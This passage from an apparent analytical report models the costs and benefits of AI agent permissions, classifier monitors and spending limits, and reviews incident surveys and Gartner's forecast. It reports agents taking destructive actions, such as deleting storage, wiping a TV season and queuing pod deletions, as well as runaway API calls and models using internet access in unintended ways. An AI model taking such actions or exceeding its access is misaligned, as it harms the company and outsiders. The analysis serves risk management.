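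Other accounts of the statistic leave out the caution. The headline of Teleport's announcement (2026) says that excessive access "drives" higher incident rates, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Over-Privileged AI Drives 4.5 Times Higher Incident Rates* uses the same verb. NHIMG, a group that publishes advice on software identities, presents the two percentages as its own research and omits the sample.

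Individual incidents give better reasons to expect narrow access to help. A token that couldn't delete storage would have prevented the PocketOS deletion, and Cline's sorting agent couldn't have run an attacker's code without a shell. These cases show how a permission leads to harm, but not how often, so they can't confirm a 4.5-fold difference. A company could estimate the effect on its own agents by narrowing access for randomly chosen teams first, then comparing how many incidents each group has and how much damage they do. It would need to measure damage because an agent with narrower permissions often makes the same mistake but does less harm.

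## When do wider permissions pay?

Wider permissions let an agent finish more of the work, but they also raise the cost of its mistakes. To compare the gain with the risk, a company can estimate the agent's net value for a month:

N × (s × v − c − a × h) − N × q × (1 − d) × L

Whether wider permissions pay depends on the value of the work the agent completes, minus the cost of running it and reviewing its work, and on the expected loss from harmful actions. An agent that handles billing questions, for example, might delete the wrong record or send a customer's data to an outsider.

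| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| N | Tasks per month | 10,000 |
| s | Share of tasks the agent completes successfully | 0.9 |
| v | Value of a successful task | $12 |
| c | Running cost per task | $1 |
| a | Share of tasks that a person reviews | Depends on the check |
| h | Cost of one review | $4 |
| q | Chance that a task includes a harmful attempt | 0.0005 |
| d | Share of harmful attempts that the check blocks | Depends on the check |
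| L | Average loss when a harmful attempt succeeds | $200 to $1,000,000 |

Five tasks a month include a harmful attempt, caused by an attack or the agent's own error. The company could have a person review every task (a = 1, d = 0.14), use a classifier that passes 2% of tasks to a person (a = 0.02, d = 0.89), or let the agent run unchecked (a = 0, d = 0).

With the classifier, each task is worth 0.9 × $12 − $1 − 0.02 × $4 = $9.72, or $97,200 a month in total. The classifier misses 11% of the five attempts each month, or 0.55 on average. If each missed attempt costs $2,000, the expected loss is $1,100 a month, which leaves $96,100.

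| Net value per month | L = $200 | L = $2,000 | L = $1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person reviews every task | $57,140 | $49,400 | −$4,242,000 |
| Classifier | $97,090 | $96,100 | −$452,800 |
| No check | $97,000 | $88,000 | −$4,902,000 |

At L = $2,000, reviewing every task costs $40,000 a month and prevents only $1,400 of losses. The classifier adds $800 in review costs and prevents $8,900 of losses. At L = $1,000,000, every option loses money, so the company has to narrow the agent's access before using it.

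The block rates come from a single Anthropic experiment with paid testers and clearly dangerous commands, and all the other inputs are assumptions. Different block rates could change the ranking. Reviewers who caught 99% of harmful attempts would beat the classifier once L exceeded about $78,000, which supports careful human review of the most dangerous work. If the classifier caught only 19%, as in the independent test on ambiguous tasks, its net value at L = $2,000 would fall to $89,100, barely more than the net value with no check.

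The example also assumes that the check never stops legitimate work. At L = $2,000, the classifier is worth $8,100 a month more than no check, an advantage it would lose if it stopped 675 tasks that would otherwise have succeeded. At L = $200, stopping eight such tasks a month would be enough. If a check lowered the task success rate by 13.4 percentage points, as CaMeL did for the strongest models, the lost tasks would cost $16,080 a month here. Even if that check blocked every harmful attempt, it would be better than no check only when L exceeded about $3,200.

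### Limiting the loss or checking the action

A company can reduce its expected loss by blocking more attempts or by making each successful one less harmful. Because the two factors are multiplied, improving one makes improving the other less valuable. Cutting L from $2,000 to $200 saves $9,000 a month without a check, but only $990 with the classifier in place. The classifier is worth $8,100 a month when L is $2,000 and $90 when L is $200. If L is below about $180, the classifier's extra reviews cost more than the losses it prevents.

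Limits and checks can therefore replace each other, but only partly, because they fail in different situations. A thief with a stolen token bypasses the classifier, but a payment limit still applies. A company can't easily cap the harm from disclosing a confidential document, so it has to prevent the disclosure. When the possible loss is very large, a check is rarely enough by itself. In the example, the classifier breaks even only if L is below about $177,000.

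The same arithmetic shows whether a new permission is worth granting. If the permission doesn't change how often harmful attempts occur, it pays when

increase in (s × v) > q × (1 − d) × increase in L.

Suppose the billing agent drafts refunds for staff to send. Letting it send them itself would raise the value of a successful task from $12 to $15, but also raise L from $2,000 to $20,000. A daily refund limit could keep L to $5,000.

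| | Extra value per task | Extra expected loss per task | Does the permission pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check, no refund limit | $2.70 | $9.00 | No |
| Classifier only | $2.70 | $0.99 | Yes |
| Refund limit only | $2.70 | $1.50 | Yes |
| Classifier and refund limit | $2.70 | $0.17 | Yes |

Either control is enough to make the permission worthwhile on average. Having both reduces the expected loss further and gives the company some protection if it has overestimated how well one of them works.

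### What an incident costs

The hardest inputs to estimate are q and L. IBM (2026) put the average cost of a data breach at $4.99 million across 602 organisations breached between March 2025 and February 2026. Malicious breaches in which the attackers used AI cost $6 million on average. Those attacks mostly involved deepfake impersonation and AI-enabled malware, so the $6 million average doesn't measure the cost of a company's own agent misusing its access.

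More than 20% of the organisations reported a breach that targeted AI models or applications. The most common causes were compromised plug-ins, applications or programming interfaces (27%) and badly configured cloud systems (27%), which suggests that the systems around a model deserve as much attention as the model. Because every organisation in the study had suffered a breach, the 20% figure doesn't measure how likely an ordinary company is to have a breach of this kind.

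The average cost of a breach is also far too high to use as L, since most harmful attempts would not lead to a breach. But even if only one successful harmful attempt in 1,000 led to a breach of average cost, breaches would add $4,990 to L, more than tripling the $2,000 in the example.

Investigations can be expensive too. OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to investigate security breaches involving its agents, according to *Investigation into AI hacks costs OpenAI over half a million dollars* (Kitson, 2026). The company was searching 50 petabytes of data for unintended activity and said the work could take months. Ninety days at that rate would cost more than $45 million. Few companies have that much data to search, but any company whose agent misbehaves has to find out what else it did.

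Surveys suggest AI failures are common. Cawley (2026), in *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent has gone rogue*, reports that the rogue-agent incidents affected the firms or their customers. Mills (2026), in *75% of Businesses Report AI Failures, Breaches, and Bias*, cites a study by the standards organisation BSI in which three in four businesses had an AI failure in the past year. Mills wrongly counts the PocketOS deletion among the incidents in the AI Security Institute's tests, so the article's other figures need some caution.

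These shares don't give a value for q, because a firm is counted after a single failure, even if its agents handled thousands of tasks. If a firm's AI handled 120,000 tasks a year and one task in about 87,000 failed, the firm would have a 75% chance of at least one failure that year. A firm can get a better estimate of q by recording the harmful attempts its own agents make, including those its controls block.

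### What the average hides

Suppose 999 of every 1,000 successful harmful actions cost $1,000 each and the other costs $1,001,000. The average loss is still $2,000, as in the example. Without a check, 60 harmful actions succeed each year, so the chance of at least one million-dollar loss is about 6%. With the classifier, it is about 0.7%. A large bank could absorb such a loss, but a small company might close even if it was profitable in other months.

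A company should therefore decide the largest loss it can survive and limit the agent's access so that the agent can't cause a larger one, even if the average looks acceptable. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and reportedly wiped a finished season. Any hours the agent had saved on routine work would have done little to make up for a show the production company could no longer air.

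The formula also leaves out harm to outsiders unless the company has to pay for it. Suppose each successful harmful action costs the company $2,000 and other people $50,000. Without a check, the company gains $88,000 a month while outsiders lose $250,000. The classifier would cut outsiders' losses to $27,500 but benefit the company by only $8,100. IANS's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026) shows how far such harm can spread. OpenAI said that some of its models had used internet access in unintended ways or lacked "the ideal restrictions". Fines and compensation can transfer some of these costs to the company, so stronger controls pay for themselves at lower levels of harm.

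A single incident can also halt many tasks. If an incident that costs $2,000 leads the company to switch off the agent for two weeks, the company also loses about $48,000 of useful work. Such interruptions appear to be common. Sinch's *Production is where the real story starts* (2026) reports that 74% of organisations with a live AI agent for customer communications had rolled back or shut down an agent because of a governance failure. Sinch sells communications software, and its survey doesn't show how long the interruptions lasted.

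Many cheap actions can also add up to a large loss. Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, recounts a case from a report by Google Cloud and the security firm Mandiant. A financial company's agent was correcting anomalies in an accounting ledger when it found a corrupted value and repeatedly tried to fix it. In under an hour, it made more than 15,000 paid calls to other software, costing about $50,000 in total, and disrupted live transactions. Each call cost only about $3, so a classifier that judged them one at a time might have allowed them all. A fixed spending limit would have stopped the agent much earlier.

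### Do controls make agents more or less profitable?

One argument is that controls make returns possible, because companies only give agents work where they have limited the possible damage. The research firm Gartner (2025) surveyed 360 IT application leaders in May and June 2025 and found that 75% were piloting or deploying some form of agent, or had already deployed one, but only 15% were considering, piloting or deploying fully autonomous ones. This is consistent with the argument, though some leaders may simply have doubted that autonomous agents would do the work well.

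Nuro, an Anthropic customer, ruled out running agents without permission checks because of security and legal concerns. According to Vorwerck, auto mode let Kai Zhou leave an agent working from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m., and it produced three pull requests in that time. Nuro's engineers also prohibit the most dangerous commands. Garner Health, another customer, gave Claude Code to all 550 employees and connected it to the company's sales, support and data systems. Its platform engineering manager, Evan Magnussen, says auto mode made a standard development process possible across the engineering organisation. Neither company reported how much money this made or saved.

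Controls can also protect work already under way. Anthropic describes a long session in which Claude tried to stop processes across roughly 2,000 pods, the units in which the company runs its software. Claude had also queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of graphics processors. The classifier flagged the commands before they ran. Anthropic didn't estimate the avoided loss, but a company that suffered such a loss would probably restrict its agents.

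Sinch's survey gives some support for this from agents that organisations withdrew. About 17% of organisations had withdrawn an agent mainly because they couldn't audit what it did, and 31% had done so because it exposed personal or customer data. Better logs and narrower access might have kept some of those agents in use.

The opposing argument is that controls destroy returns by slowing work down. IBM and Oxford Economics surveyed 1,667 senior executives between April and June 2026. EconoTimes' *IBM Survey Finds Few AI Executives Control Investment Decisions* (2026) reports that governance, risk or compliance had delayed AI-driven action for 75%. The figure doesn't show how long the delays lasted or how many prevented a mistake.

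Controls also take engineers' time. According to BriefGlance's *74% of Enterprises Roll Back AI Customer Agents Due to Governance Failures* (2026), 84% of AI engineering teams in Sinch's survey spent at least half their time on safety infrastructure. Suppose five engineers who cost $15,000 a month each spend half their time on a control as effective as the classifier in the example. Their work on it costs $37,500 a month. At L = $2,000, the control saves $0.81 per task, so it pays for itself only above about 46,000 tasks a month. A large company can spread this cost over more tasks, which may help explain Tinkoff and colleagues' finding that large companies were scaling agents faster than small ones.

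Permission prompts can make people avoid the controls altogether. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had skipped permission checks or turned off prompts for shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks off. At Gusto, frequent prompts were pushing engineers towards bypassing the checks. One engineer, Martin Emde, had started 2,425 sessions since December, so even a one-minute interruption in each would have taken about 40 hours.

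Some employees use AI tools that their company hasn't approved, which security teams call shadow AI. *Shadow AI Doubles to 43% of Breaches* (Callahan, 2026) uses IBM's breach data to report that shadow AI's share of breaches rose to 43%, from 20% in 2025. Mills puts the average cost of these breaches at $5.39 million, about 8% more than the overall average. Controls may have driven some employees to unapproved tools, but others may have wanted a feature that the approved tool lacked, or had no approved tool.

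Callahan also reports that 92% of organisations with AI-related breaches lacked basic access controls. Showing that controls help would require a comparison with organisations that avoided breaches, since they may have lacked these controls just as often.

Sinch found that 81% of organisations with fully mature guardrails had withdrawn an agent, compared with 74% overall. It thinks it more likely that these organisations detect failures that others miss than that controls make agents fail. They may also have built their guardrails in response to an earlier failure, or run more agents. Withdrawing an agent can also be a sensible control if it would otherwise keep exposing customers' data.

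A control's effect on returns depends mainly on how much work it adds to ordinary tasks. Reviewing every task takes time even when nothing is wrong, whereas a refund limit interrupts the agent only when the agent reaches it. Fixed limits take work to configure, but they can justify access that would otherwise be too risky, as in the refund example. For the remaining decisions, Gusto's Chad Kunsman weighs the time saved against the mistakes the agent could reasonably make and how catastrophic they would be, which is essentially the same comparison as in the formula.

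### How has Gartner's forecast fared?

In June 2025, Gartner (2025) predicted that companies would cancel more than 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value and inadequate risk controls. The announcement cited a poll of 3,412 webinar attendees about how much their organisations had invested in agents, not how many projects they had cancelled. The poll therefore provides no direct evidence for the 40% figure, which was a judgement by Gartner's analysts.

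The forecast has just over a year left and is still unresolved, and Gartner has continued to repeat it. Blake (2026) reports in *Agentic AI Governance Gaps Risk $206.5B in Spend* that the firm also expects spending on agentic AI to rise by 139% in 2026. Both predictions could come true. For example, a company with ten $100,000 projects could cancel four and spend $400,000 on each of the other six, raising its total spending by 140%.

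Gartner's analysts describe companies as selective. In ITPro's *The AI rollback nobody wants to talk about* (2026), Gartner's Anushree Verma says that interest in moving agents into production is accelerating, but that deployments without tangible value will be hard to sustain. ITPro describes this as pruning rather than abandonment. Among leaders of IT infrastructure and operations, Gartner (2026) found that AI failures were most common in automatic repairs and in workflows that agents manage. Leaders often expected more than the tools could reliably do. Agents also need permission to change live systems for these repairs and workflows, so both weak performance and weak controls can count against a project.

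The available figures on abandonment measure different things. *Enterprises need to connect AI to the right data* (Hale, 2026) reports that over half of firms have abandoned AI projects because of unclear goals. That figure covers all kinds of AI, and a firm that dropped one project out of 20 would count. The closest figure is from the EMA survey, in which companies had paused indefinitely or ended 31% of their agent pilots. Some of those pilots could resume, and some pilots that were still running could end before 2028.

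The forecast may be hard to judge even then. Gartner estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies claiming to sell agentic AI really did, and that many others had relabelled chatbots and older automation software. The cancellation rate will depend on whether projects using the relabelled products count. A high rate wouldn't necessarily mean companies had wasted their money, since ending a cheap pilot early can prevent a much larger loss.

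A Gartner analyst repeated the forecast in Tokyo on 26 August 2026, according to DIGITAL X's *エージェント型AIプロジェクトは2027年末までに4割が中止、ガートナーが説く回避策* (2026). The analyst advised companies to use agents only where they can expect a reliable return, understand and tolerate the risk of malfunction, keep the agent in a sandbox and back up the data. In the formula's terms, the value of the work should be high and the possible loss low before the agent starts.
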